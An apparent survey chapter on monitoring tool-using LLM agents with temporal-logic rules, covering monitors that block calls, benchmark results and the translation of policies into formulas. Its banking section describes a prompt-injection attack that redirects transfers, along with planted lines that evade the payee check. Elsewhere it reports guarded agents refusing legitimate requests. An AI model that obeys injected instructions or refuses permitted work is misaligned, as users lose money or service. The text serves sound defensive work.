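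The second step can greatly increase the number of states. Suppose a rule requires the tenth call from the end to be an email. A nondeterministic automaton with 11 states can check this by branching at each email and counting nine more calls. A DFA has to keep track of which of the last ten calls were emails, because any of them could turn out to be the tenth from the end, and this takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

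The common patterns don't have this problem because each needs very little memory. The precedence rule depends on whether a policy check has happened, and the response rule depends on whether an email is outstanding. "At most two searches" needs four states, for zero, one, two and more than two searches.

Combining rules can still make an automaton large. Twenty unrelated two-state rules have 2²⁰ combinations of states, more than a million, while 20 separate automata have 40 states in total. The three refund rules have 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, but four states are enough: no check yet, checked with no email owed, checked with an email owed, and a single state for every run that has already broken a prohibition or the required order.

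### Four verdicts on a run that may continue

An accepting state in the middle of a run shows only that the rule would hold if the run stopped there. A monitor, the program that reads the events one by one, should also report whether later calls could change the result. De Giacomo and colleagues use four verdicts for this. For a rule φ and the trace so far, π, they are:

- **Permanently satisfied:** π satisfies φ, and so does every continuation of π.
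- **Satisfied for now:** π satisfies φ, but at least one continuation violates it.
- **Violated for now:** π violates φ, but at least one continuation satisfies it.
- **Permanently violated:** π violates φ, and so does every continuation.

The verdict depends on which states the automaton can still reach. The rule is permanently satisfied if the current state is accepting and no rejecting state is reachable, and permanently violated if the current state is rejecting and no accepting state is reachable. Otherwise the verdict is provisional. A program can compute the verdict once for every state and then look it up after each event.

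The table shows the verdicts as R unfolds. The last column is the existence rule for the order 118 test.

| Latest event in R | Precedence | Absence: `G ¬delete_record` | Response | Existence: `F refund` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | satisfied for now | satisfied for now | satisfied for now | violated for now |
| `check_policy` | permanently satisfied | satisfied for now | satisfied for now | violated for now |
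| `refund` | permanently satisfied | satisfied for now | violated for now | permanently satisfied |
| `email` | permanently satisfied | satisfied for now | satisfied for now | permanently satisfied |

In run B, the refund permanently violates the precedence rule, even though a check follows it. The verdict on the absence rule stays provisional while the run continues without a deletion, because the agent could still delete a record. When a run ends, no more calls can follow, so every provisional verdict becomes final. Run E, for example, ends without a refund, which violates `F refund`.

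*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) criticises RV-LTL, the source of this four-way scheme, because its provisional verdicts can be arbitrary. RV-LTL reaches them by judging an unfinished run as if it were complete. In the paper's example of a light, the provisional verdict depends only on the light's last observed status. Similarly, under the response rule, an agent that has sent an email after each of 50 refunds and has just made the 51st refund gets "violated for now", the same verdict as an agent that never sends emails. This is a serious weakness for systems that run indefinitely, since they may never get a better verdict. For an agent whose run soon ends, it mostly means that nobody should treat "violated for now" as an alarm.

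Separate monitors can also miss conflicts between rules. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a booking process in which a customer who has paid must eventually get a ticket, but no customer may both get a ticket and cancel the registration. Suppose a customer pays and then cancels. The ticket rule is only violated for now, since a ticket could still come, and the exclusion rule is satisfied for now, but no continuation can satisfy both. A monitor for the conjunction of all the rules reports a permanent violation at the cancellation, before either rule is permanently violated by itself. Testing the rules for contradictions in advance would not reveal the problem, because customers who don't cancel can satisfy both. It therefore makes sense to run a combined monitor, if it stays small enough, alongside the separate ones, which identify the rule at fault when only one is involved.

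### Stopping a call before it runs

The model only proposes a call, and the surrounding software executes it, so a monitor can test the call before it runs. The monitor computes the state the call would lead to. If the rule would be permanently violated in that state, the software rejects the call and the monitor keeps its old state. Otherwise, the tool runs and the monitor moves to the new state. In B, the software would reject the refund while the precedence automaton was still in "waiting". The agent could then check the policy and propose the refund again. In F, the software would reject the deletion.

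A monitor should block only permanent violations. Every correct refund puts the response automaton into "owed", which is a provisional violation, so a monitor that blocked those too would prevent all refunds.

The plain response rule can never stop a call, because the agent could still send the email later, so no unfinished trace violates the rule permanently. The checker can only decide whether the run satisfies the rule once the run ends. Immediate succession, `G(refund → X email)`, can stop a call, since any call other than the email right after a refund violates it permanently.

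A system can still enforce an outstanding duty by not letting the agent finish until the duty is met. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that guides agents through written procedures, treats the end of a run as a call named `done` and blocks it while a duty is open. For example, a travel agent must complete a booking before it can stop. The same method would keep a refund agent from finishing without sending the email. If the email server is down, though, the agent can neither meet the requirement nor stop, so a real system would need a way to hand such cases to a person.

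Rules about a tool's result can be checked only after the tool has run, and by then the call may already have had an effect. Xiao and colleagues point out that their system can keep an unacceptable result from reaching the agent, but this doesn't undo what the tool did.

### ContrAgent

ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, uses the same rules to block calls during a run and to judge recorded traces. For safety rules, where every violation becomes irreversible at some point in the run, they prove that live monitoring and replaying the same finished trace agree on whether there was a violation. The proof assumes that the environment behaved as required, for instance that the policy service supplied valid information. ContrAgent states such assumptions separately from the agent's obligations, which helps a team tell a faulty service from a faulty agent.

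ContrAgent could catch the four small violations in which each call was legitimate on its own because a DFA's state depends on earlier events, so the same call can lead to different verdicts.

In practice, ContrAgent doesn't build the whole automaton. It keeps the part of the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy, known as the residual formula, and rewrites it after each event. After a refund, the response rule becomes

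`F email ∧ G(refund → F email)`

and an email turns it back into the original rule. Each residual formula plays the role of a DFA state, and ContrAgent creates only those that the run reaches. The drawback is that it recognises a permanent violation only when the residual simplifies to "false". A formula such as `F email ∧ G ¬email` is impossible to satisfy, but simple rewriting may not reveal this, so the report can come later than it would from a complete automaton.

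Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures. They used 40 tasks from each of its seven domains, some that the procedure permits and some that it forbids. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
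| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the second model also prevented most forbidden actions, but partly by making the agent refuse legitimate requests. This problem was worse for larger procedures. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. In the healthcare domain, however, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after a call was blocked, although it was allowed to.

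SOPBench suits this method well because the researchers could compile its rules from a procedure already structured as a tree. Prose policies are harder to translate. The high blocking rate also may not carry over to other runs of the same tasks. On recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the same rules caught about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the rules. Correcting the most influential proposition, whether the target action had succeeded, raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

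### Agent-C: is there still a compliant way to finish?

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that tests proposed calls differently. Agent-C adds the call to the trace and allows it only if a logic solver determines that some finite continuation would satisfy all the rules. In the terms used above, it blocks a call that would make the rules, taken together, permanently violated. Requiring every continuation to comply would be too strict, because an agent can nearly always break a rule later.

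If the refund agent has only looked up the order and then proposes a refund, Agent-C rejects it because no later call can put a policy check before that refund. If the agent has already checked the policy, Agent-C allows the refund because the agent can still send an email afterward. Since the solver checks all the rules together, it would also reject the cancellation in the booking example.

When the model replies without calling a tool, Agent-C checks whether the run can end there. If the run has met all its duties, Agent-C marks the end as safe. If the email is still missing, it marks the end as an error but doesn't send the email itself. Agent-C comes with a proof that every run with a safe ending complies with the formal rules. The proof doesn't cover runs that end in an error, or policies that were translated incorrectly into those rules.

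After a rejection, the model has to produce something else. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the tool call and generate it again. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C prompts their models again from the beginning. If repeated attempts fail, it records an error that the model can read before its next call.

Kamath and colleagues evaluated Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with a language model playing the customer. They repeated the runs three times. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules with triggers and conditions, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against the written policy. "Completed" in the table means that the agent both finished the task and followed the policy.

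| Model and protection | Retail: compliant | Retail: completed | Airline: compliant | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
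| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |

The perfect compliance is unsurprising, because Agent-C rejects any call that breaks the encoded policy. The completion figures are more informative. They show that blocking calls need not reduce the number of completed tasks, at least when the model gets a chance to correct itself. They don't show that Agent-C makes agents better at the tasks themselves, because an unprotected run that reached the right result by breaking a rule counts as a failure. Unprotected Qwen3-32B therefore could not have scored above 37.7% on retail. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B.

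The researchers also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal, such as cancelling someone else's order. Unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in five of the 17 retail tasks (29.4%). With Agent-C, no model did so in either domain.

The protection increased the average time for ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds. Going back within a call worked better than prompting again. With the smaller Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, it raised completion from 36.5% to 42.1% and reduced the average output per run from 600 to 359 tokens (the word fragments that a model generates).

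Agent-C's test can be too optimistic, because a compliant ending may depend on tool results the agent doesn't control. Suppose an email must follow every refund, and the agent may send an email only after a successful address lookup. Agent-C would allow the refund before the lookup, since the lookup might succeed. If the lookup then fails, the refund has already been made and the agent is not permitted to send the required email. Anand and colleagues address this uncertainty by modelling the run as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment determines the results. Under a strict version of this game, the agent would have to look up the address before making the refund.

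## Rules about arguments, data and elapsed time

Run D, which pays 118 dollars instead of 40, calls the same tools in the same order as run R, so no formula over tool names can accept R and reject D. To catch the mistake, a rule has to check the calls' arguments and results.

### Propositions computed from arguments

The smallest extension changes only the event mapping. A developer defines a proposition `refund_over_100`, which is true at a position if the event there is a refund of more than 100 dollars, and adds the rule `G ¬refund_over_100`. D violates it at position 2. The logic still receives only true or false values, so automata, provisional verdicts and live blocking all work as before.

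The cap catches D partly by luck. If the order number had been 95, the agent would have paid 95 dollars for a 40-dollar item, and the cap would not have caught it.

A missing argument can also hide a violation. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks agents' calls with a logic solver, treats a condition on a missing argument as false. Suppose the refund tool pays the full price when a call gives no amount. Under the same convention, `refund_over_100` is false, so the rule holds even when the tool refunds more than 100. The version `G(refund → amount_at_most_100)` is safer, because the missing amount makes `amount_at_most_100` false and the run fails.

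Propositions that depend on matching text need particular care. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) identified approvals by searching tool names for certain strings. One was `ack`, for "acknowledge", which also occurs in `invite_user_to_slack`. Until the researchers found the error, every such invitation counted as an approval and suppressed the later rules in that run.

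AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez's framework, has ready-made propositions for arguments. `CalledWith(refund, {amount: 40})` is true if at least one refund in the trace has that amount, so a run that refunds 40 dollars and then 118 dollars still satisfies it. Elkoussy and Perez define these propositions over the whole trace, not the current position, so `G(Called(refund) → F Called(email))` holds even when the email came before the refund. To check order, a developer has to use the ordering propositions, such as `InOrder`, or write a custom one that takes the position into account.

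### Counters and arithmetic

A better rule for D compares the refund with what the customer paid. The event mapping can track two numbers: `paid`, the amount that the latest `get_order` call returned, and `refunded`, the total of all refunds so far. The rule is then `G(refunded ≤ paid)`. In R, both numbers are 40 after the refund. In D, `refunded` rises to 118 while `paid` stays at 40, so the rule fails at position 2. Because `refunded` is a running total, the rule also catches an agent that refunds 40 dollars twice, even though each refund would pass if checked on its own.

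If the monitor does the arithmetic, the formula remains ordinary LTLf, but the logic can also include the arithmetic itself. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) defines an arithmetic version of LTLf in which each position of the trace assigns a value to every variable, and x′ means the value of x at the next position. One of its examples, `(x′ ≥ x) U (x = 10)`, requires that x never fall until it reaches 10. For the refund agent, `G(refunded′ ≥ refunded)` would require that the total refunded never fall. At the last position, which has no next value, a comparison with x′ counts as true, as a formula under weak next does.

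Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, show that monitoring is undecidable in general when formulas can compare values at different positions, a comparison known as lookahead. No program can always give the right verdict, because it would have to consider every possible continuation of the run. A formula with lookahead can describe a whole-number variable rising or falling by one between steps, and can compare it with zero. Two such variables are enough to describe each step of a simple computer, and no program can decide for every such computer whether it ever halts.

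The problem is decidable for formulas without lookahead, such as `G(refunded ≤ paid)`, and for some formulas with lookahead, roughly those for which a finite summary of past values contains everything that could matter later. A team that only checks finished runs can ignore this problem because it already knows all the values.

### Variables and quantifiers

The rule `G(refunded ≤ paid)` can still hold after an excessive refund if a customer has several orders. Suppose the agent looks up order 118, for which the customer paid 40 dollars, and then order 205, for which she paid 300. If the agent then refunds 118 dollars for order 118, the rule holds because `paid` contains 300, the value from the latest lookup. The rule needs a variable to express that the refund and the lookup must concern the same order.

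First-order temporal logic adds variables and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). One of Elkoussy and Perez's examples is the rule that an agent must eventually close every file it opens:

`∀f G(open(f) → F close(f))`

Suppose an agent makes these five calls: `open(a.txt)`, `open(b.txt)`, `close(a.txt)`, `open(c.txt)`, `close(c.txt)`. The rule over tool names alone, `G(open → F close)`, holds because some `close` follows each `open`. To evaluate the version with a variable, AgentLTL collects the files that occur in the trace, puts each one into the formula and evaluates the resulting formulas separately:

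| File | Expanded formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `a.txt` | `G(open(a.txt) → F close(a.txt))` | true |
| `b.txt` | `G(open(b.txt) → F close(b.txt))` | **false** |
| `c.txt` | `G(open(c.txt) → F close(c.txt))` | true |

"For every" joins the results with "and" ("there is" would use "or"), so the run violates the rule. The table also shows which file the agent left open. The expanded formulas contain no variables, so any LTLf checker can evaluate them. Two nested quantifiers over 20 orders and 30 payees produce 600 formulas, which is still little work for a program.

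Developers need to choose the set of values carefully. If it contains only the files that the agent opened, the rule cannot detect a file that the agent should have opened but didn't. If the set is empty, a "for every" condition is true and a "there is" condition is false. The first case is vacuous satisfaction again, and it affected one of Elkoussy and Perez's experiments, in which agents answered questions about software repositories. A rule required every file path, identifier and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. When the researchers told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from retrieved evidence, the share of answers that passed the rule but were wrong rose from 1.6% to 9.7%, while the share that passed and were right rose only from 0% to 3.4%. The additional passes were mostly refusals, which contained no paths, identifiers or numbers to check.

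For the refund agent, `∀o (¬refund(o) W check_policy(o))` requires a policy check on the same order before any refund. It closes a gap in the earlier precedence rules, which accepted a check on one order and a refund on another. The rule for D can now be exact:

`G ∀o ∀x (refund(o, x) → O ∃p (paid(o, p) ∧ x ≤ p))`

Whenever the agent refunds x dollars for order o, an earlier lookup must have shown that the customer paid p dollars for that order, and x must be no more than p. In D, o is 118, x is 118 and the only possible p is 40, so D breaks the rule. This rule accepts two refunds of 40 dollars each, which the running total rejects, so a careful team would use both kinds of rule, with a separate total for each order.

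### Looking back at earlier data

Rules about data often look backwards because the information that justifies a call has to exist before the call. Besides O ("once"), a useful past operator is "since". The formula φ S ψ is true if ψ was true at some position up to now and φ has been true at every position after it. Kekatos and colleagues use it in a rule for a building-control agent, which may choose a setpoint above 28 only during maintenance:

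`G ∀z ∀v (setpoint(z, v) ∧ v > 28 → (¬maint_off S maint_on))`

The part with `S` is true if maintenance began and hasn't ended since. If the rule used `O maint_on` instead, a single maintenance period would permit high settings forever.

Past operators need more memory when they have time limits or variables. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) explains that a time limit requires storing a set of time intervals in addition to the state from the previous step. Variables also add memory because the monitor may have to store every order or payee that has appeared.

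Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) combines all of these features. "First-order" refers to the variables and quantifiers, and "metric" to time limits on the operators. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) describes an early version by Chomicki, who used past operators to check constraints on databases. Basin and colleagues later extended it to future operators with a deadline. MonPoly, a program that monitors MFOTL rules, still treats a log much like a database. Each event becomes one or more facts, such as `transfer(p)`, and an account lookup can produce a `known_payee` fact for every person or company it lists.

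Kekatos and colleagues use MFOTL to protect a banking agent from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In two recorded runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account that also appears in the past transactions. In the other, an email contains the attacker's instructions, and the money goes to an account that appears nowhere else. The tool names are the same, but only the second run violates this rule:

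`G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))`

MonPoly instead takes a pattern that describes a violation, `transfer(p) ∧ ¬O known_payee(p)`, and reports every match. The paper also prints this pattern with "always, for every payee" in front of it, which would literally require the agent to pay every possible payee and to know none of them. To reuse the rule, readers need the pattern without that prefix.

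The rule also blocks a legitimate first payment to a supplier, so a usable policy would allow new payees after explicit confirmation. The rule flagged 70% of successful attacks in recorded banking runs, so other checks could catch some of the rest.

Attackers may also be able to write into the data that the rule relies on. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that named the attacker's account in the format of an account record, the rule accepted the transfer in 94% of the 403 runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to count a payee as known only if it appeared in the response to a lookup the agent itself had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule's other verdicts stayed the same. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get a transfer accepted.

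### Elapsed time

Position in the trace shows which call came first but not how much time passed between them. For rules about time, each event needs a timestamp, and the temporal operators need limits. `O[0,24] consent(o)` means that someone gave consent for o at most 24 hours ago. The rule that an agent may export data only with recent consent is:

`G ∀o (export(o) → O[0,24] consent(o))`

Kekatos and colleagues ran this rule through MonPoly on a short log they had written themselves, with times in hours:

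| Time | Event | Age of latest consent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `consent(1)` | | |
| 12 | `export(1)` | 12 hours | allowed |
| 48 | `export(1)` | 48 hours | **violation** |
| 50 | `consent(1)` | | |
| 60 | `export(1)` | 10 hours | allowed |

The three exports are identical calls, so their verdicts differ only because of timing. Without the time limit, the first consent would permit all three.

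The formula accepts a consent that is exactly 24 hours old, although the paper describes the rule as requiring consent less than 24 hours old. If a log rounds times down to the hour, a consent that is 24 hours and 59 minutes old can also pass. The formula ignores withdrawals, whereas `¬withdraw(o) S[0,24] consent(o)` also requires that the person has not withdrawn the consent since giving it.

Consent given 12 hours ago will often come from an earlier conversation, so the monitor may need a log that covers several runs. In a regression test, a developer should set the time of consent relative to the start of the test. With a fixed date, the test would start failing a day later even though the agent had not changed.

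Time limits also make rate limits possible. Another rule in the same study reports a violation when an agent operates a device three times within six hours, and MonPoly counts the matching events in that moving window. The log gives each operation its own number because MonPoly works with sets of facts and would otherwise count three identical commands as one.

A deadline can also apply to future events. `G(refund → F[0,24] email)` requires an email within 24 hours of every refund. Unlike the plain response rule, it is permanently violated if the deadline passes without an email. An agent that has stopped produces no more events, so the monitor needs another signal, such as a regular clock event, to detect that the deadline has passed.

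### One query to a solver

VIGIL checks rules about data by turning a rule and a trace into a single logic problem, which it gives to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. This program searches for values that make a set of formulas all true, or proves that there are none. The formulas can include numbers and equality as well as true-or-false values.

Suppose a customer reports two broken orders, 118 and 119, and the agent makes these calls:

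| Position | Call |
|---|---|
| 0 | `check_policy(118)` |
| 1 | `refund(118)` |
| 2 | `refund(119)` |
| 3 | `email` |

The rule is that a refund for an order needs an earlier policy check on that order. VIGIL first writes down the facts of the trace, for instance that the tool at position 2 is `refund`, that its order is 119 and that position 1 comes before position 2. It then turns the rule into one condition for each event. The condition for position 2 is:

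`tool₂ = refund → (tool₀ = check_policy ∧ order₀ = order₂) ∨ (tool₁ = check_policy ∧ order₁ = order₂)`

The condition has one alternative for each earlier event, which is another form of quantifier expansion. Event 0 is a policy check, but on order 118, and event 1 isn't a policy check. Both alternatives are false, so the condition contradicts the facts. The conditions for the other three events hold.

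The solver therefore reports that the facts and the conditions cannot all be true, so the run violates the rule. It also returns an unsatisfiable core, a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the facts. Here the core contains only the condition for position 2, so VIGIL can identify `refund(119)` as the offending call. If a run contains two unchecked refunds, the core contains the condition for only one of them, and finding the other takes another query.

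Li and colleagues demonstrate the method on a recorded run in which an agent processed dashcam video. The agent estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to pick out moving objects. The policy required the agent to check the estimate before any later step used it, but the agent checked only the final result. The core identifies the step that used the unchecked estimate.

Checking a recorded trace doesn't need a solver, because all the values are known and a simple loop over the events would find the same false condition. A solver is most useful when something is still unknown, as in Agent-C, which checks whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. Kamath and colleagues also give their rule language quantifiers, so those checks can involve data. VIGIL's language can require two values to be equal but has no "less than", so the rule that compares D's refund with the customer's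 payment would need an additional proposition.

### Costs

A checker can evaluate any of these rules on a finished trace, because the trace contains finitely many events and values. Prediction is harder because a future call could introduce a new payee or amount. In full first-order temporal logic, no program can always determine whether some continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules.

Practical monitors avoid the problem by restricting what developers can write. MonPoly requires each variable to have a positive condition that limits its possible values. It can check `transfer(p) ∧ ¬O known_payee(p)` because only the payees of actual transfers matter, whereas `¬O known_payee(p)` alone would match infinitely many values of `p`. Limits on future operators are also common. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) notes that almost all monitoring methods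 for timed rules either require deadlines on future operators or impose another restriction, such as whole-number times, because it is hard to keep memory use independent of the trace's length.

Checking is fast once the rules are written. In Kekatos and colleagues' tests, MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second and used at most 14 megabytes of memory. VIGIL, which detected 69 of the 72 violating runs in its main test, took an average of 4.38 seconds per trace, but the solver stage took only 0.27 seconds. Most of the remaining time went to translating the written policy into rules with a language model. A team can do this translation once and save the rules.

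Getting the right data into the log is probably the larger burden. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, the state before and after, and the trust domain (how far the monitor may trust the data's origin). They found no real timestamps in three collections of recorded agent runs (AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge), so they wrote their own logs for the timed rules. Those logs show that the rules work as intended, but not how often real agents break them.

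Adding a field doesn't help if the agent never has a chance to fill it. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can't approve anything the agent proposes later. In τ-bench, where the user and the agent have a conversation, 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded runs contained explicit permission before a call that changed data.

### Beyond the reach of these rules

A rule can't reliably check what free text means, even when the log is complete. A text pattern can check that the refund email contains the amount and the order number, but it can't reliably detect a promise to send the money sooner than the company's terms allow, because the agent can phrase that promise in many ways. Kekatos and colleagues put about 29% of the attacks in STAC in this category, because the harm lies in the content of a message or in the agent's trust in what a tool returned.

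Rules also miss actions that happen inside a script. In one run that VIGIL wrongly accepted, the agent called `secure_archive.py`, which wrote files to an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the originals. The policy required an integrity check between those two steps, but the trace contained only the call to the script. VIGIL treats any action missing from the trace as not having happened, so it can overlook a forbidden deletion inside a script or report a required check as missing when the script performed it. Logging at the systems that the script uses, such as the file system or the payment service, would record some of these actions.

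Each formula describes one trace at a time, so it can't express a requirement that compares runs. Elkoussy and Perez mention non-interference between parallel tool calls, meaning that one call must not affect another. A refund desk might require that two customers with identical orders get the same decision whatever their names are. Each customer's trace can look correct on its own even if the decisions differ. A developer can check two recorded runs by merging their logs, adding a run identifier to each event and comparing the decisions with an ordinary first-order rule. This check covers only recorded runs, so it can't establish that the agent would treat every such pair alike.

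## Obtaining rules from policy documents and past runs

A checker needs rules, but most policies exist only as prose. A company's handbook might include the sentence "agents may refund an order once the policy has been checked". Staff will understand this well enough, but anyone who turns it into a formula has to settle several questions it leaves open.

### One sentence, several formulas

The shortest translation is the precedence rule, `¬refund W check_policy`, under which one check covers every later refund. The handbook may mean something stricter, and each stricter reading has its own formula:

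| Reading | Formula | A run that violates it but satisfies the shortest translation |
|---|---|---|
| Each refund needs a new check | `(¬refund W check_policy) ∧ G(refund → WX (¬refund W check_policy))` | `check_policy(118)`, `refund(118)`, `refund(118)` |
| The check must concern the same order | `∀o (¬refund(o) W check_policy(o))` | `check_policy(118)`, `refund(119)` |
| The check must allow the refund | `¬refund W refund_allowed` | `check_policy(118)` with the result "not allowed", `refund(118)` |

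The stricter readings can also disagree with each other. Suppose a customer has two broken orders, and the agent checks 118, checks 119, refunds 118 and refunds 119. Most people would accept this run. The first formula in the table rejects it because no check comes between the two refunds. The second accepts it, but also allows two refunds of order 118 after a single check. Applying the first formula to each order separately gives the right result in both cases. MENTOR, the system that guides agents through written procedures, also separates cases this way. In Anand and colleagues' travel example, a distance check for Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

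The developer also needs a decision on what counts as a check. A call to `check_policy` that returns an answer surely does, but it's less clear whether a call that times out counts, or whether reading the refund terms through `search_kb` does. The person responsible for the policy should decide, and short runs like those in the table are a good way to ask them. The developer encodes the decision in the event mapping, so someone who reviews only the formula won't see it.

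### Experts writing rules by hand

Writing temporal logic is harder than the small number of operators suggests. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students in a university logic course and researchers who had already used LTL. The questions concerned simple systems, such as a panel with three coloured lights. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a given formula.

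Writing formulas caused the most errors. In the main survey, students got 47% of the formulas wrong, compared with 23% of the translations into English. The 29 researchers got 28% of their formulas wrong. The students' usual error rate may be lower, because they normally worked with a tool that could test what a formula meant, while the survey let them check only the syntax.

The most common mistake was leaving out "always". Some participants read the "then" part of an "if … then" as referring to the next moment, and others added an "always" where it didn't belong. The following table shows how these mistakes, and one about "exactly once", would affect the refund rules.

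| Intended rule | Mistaken formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| An email follows every refund. | `refund → F email` | Tests only the first call, so a run that begins with `get_order` passes even without an email. |
| An email comes directly after every refund. | `G(refund → email)` | Requires both calls at the same position, so every run with a refund fails. |
| No refund comes before the policy check. | `(G ¬refund) U check_policy` | Rejects the correct run R, because R contains a refund after the check. |
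| The agent makes exactly one refund. | `F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund)` | Accepts two refunds followed by an email, because no refund follows the second one. |

The third mistake corresponds to the formula `G(Red) U (not Red)`, which participants often wrote. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but under the usual definition of "until" it is true whenever the red light is off at the start. A program that checks only for unsatisfiable formulas would therefore miss this mistake.

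In a later study that covered finite traces, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed 24 people, mostly attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace logics for AI. About 34% of the formulas the participants wrote were wrong, compared with 8% of their judgements about traces. Two groups of students who had taken a course on the subject got 21% and 25% of the formulas wrong and at most 3% of the judgements.

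Part of that gap comes from the format, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. But the gap is still large enough to suggest a practical way to divide the work. A refund manager who doesn't know formal logic can judge whether a run is acceptable, and a developer can then test the formula against those judgments.

### Language models translating policy text

Translating a handbook's hundreds of requirements into rules by hand is slow, so several systems use a language model. ShieldAgent, the LTL-based checker for web agents, uses GPT-4o in two steps. The model first splits the document into separate policies and records, for each one, the definitions of its terms, the conditions under which it applies, the requirement and the passage it came from. It then writes one or more rules for each policy and lists the propositions they use.

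The first version of a rule may be vague or wrong, so ShieldAgent revises the set repeatedly. The model corrects formulas against the original definitions, replaces propositions that nobody could observe, and splits compound rules into simpler ones. These revisions can create duplicates, so another step groups similar propositions and merges overlapping rules. Human experts may then review the result.

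One of Chen and colleagues' published examples shows why that review is useful. GitLab's handbook forbids users to access, modify, delete or spread confidential information without authorisation. ShieldAgent's rule for deletion is, in the notation used here:

`(is_confidential_data ∧ ¬is_authorized_user) → ¬delete_data`

The formula uses the proposition `is_authorized_user`, but the accompanying list defines `user_authorized` instead. The formula also lacks an "always", which is harmless in ShieldAgent because it evaluates the relevant rules at every action. In an ordinary LTLf checker, the same formula would test only the first event of each run, which is the error Greenman and colleagues found most often in people.

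ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the violated rules in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. That figure describes the whole system, including the models that decide whether each proposition is true, so it doesn't measure translation accuracy. Chen and colleagues expect some extracted rules to be inaccurate, so ShieldAgent learns a weight for each rule instead of treating every violation as decisive. Weights may help a live safeguard, but they make a regression test harder to interpret, because a developer who sees a failure wants to know which requirement the agent broke.

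Accuracy can look much worse when translation is measured directly. A survey by Dantas and colleagues cites a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations had the right meaning. Wrong translations often have valid syntax, so a syntax check gives little protection. The benchmark used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by its preconditions and effects, and the rates for temporal logic could be quite different. The survey also gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty. But mistranslated rules caused false alarms in tests of VIGIL, the solver-based checker, so a team should measure accuracy on its own policy before trusting the rules.

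MENTOR builds such a measurement into the translation. One model translates the manual into rules, while another writes sample traces and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program runs the rules on the traces and reports every disagreement. The first model can then revise the rules or contest the label by citing the manual, and a third model resolves any remaining disputes. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for this process and found that agents complied less often when weaker models produced the rules. They note that agreement on the sample traces doesn't prove that the rules capture the whole manual.

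### Comparing two translations with a solver

The sample traces in MENTOR cover only the situations that a model generated. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, uses a solver to search for the disagreements instead. It starts with a manual and a list of tools. A language model then generates a specific task and writes checks for it. For example, if the task is to buy a particular monitor that is in stock, the agent must not create a purchase order.

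Separately, the model describes the same part of the manual as a world model, which specifies when each tool may run and what it changes. Z3, an SMT solver, then compares the two descriptions over all traces of up to 16 calls. Applied to the refund agent, the comparison would work like this:

- **Checks that are too weak.** Suppose the checks require some policy check to come before some refund, while the world model allows a refund only after a check. Z3 can return `refund`, `check_policy`, `refund`. This trace passes the checks because a policy check comes before the second refund, but the first refund breaks the world model.
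- **Checks that are too strict.** Suppose one check requires `get_order` before `check_policy`, and the world model doesn't. Z3 can return `check_policy`, `get_order`, `refund`, `email`, which fails only that check.

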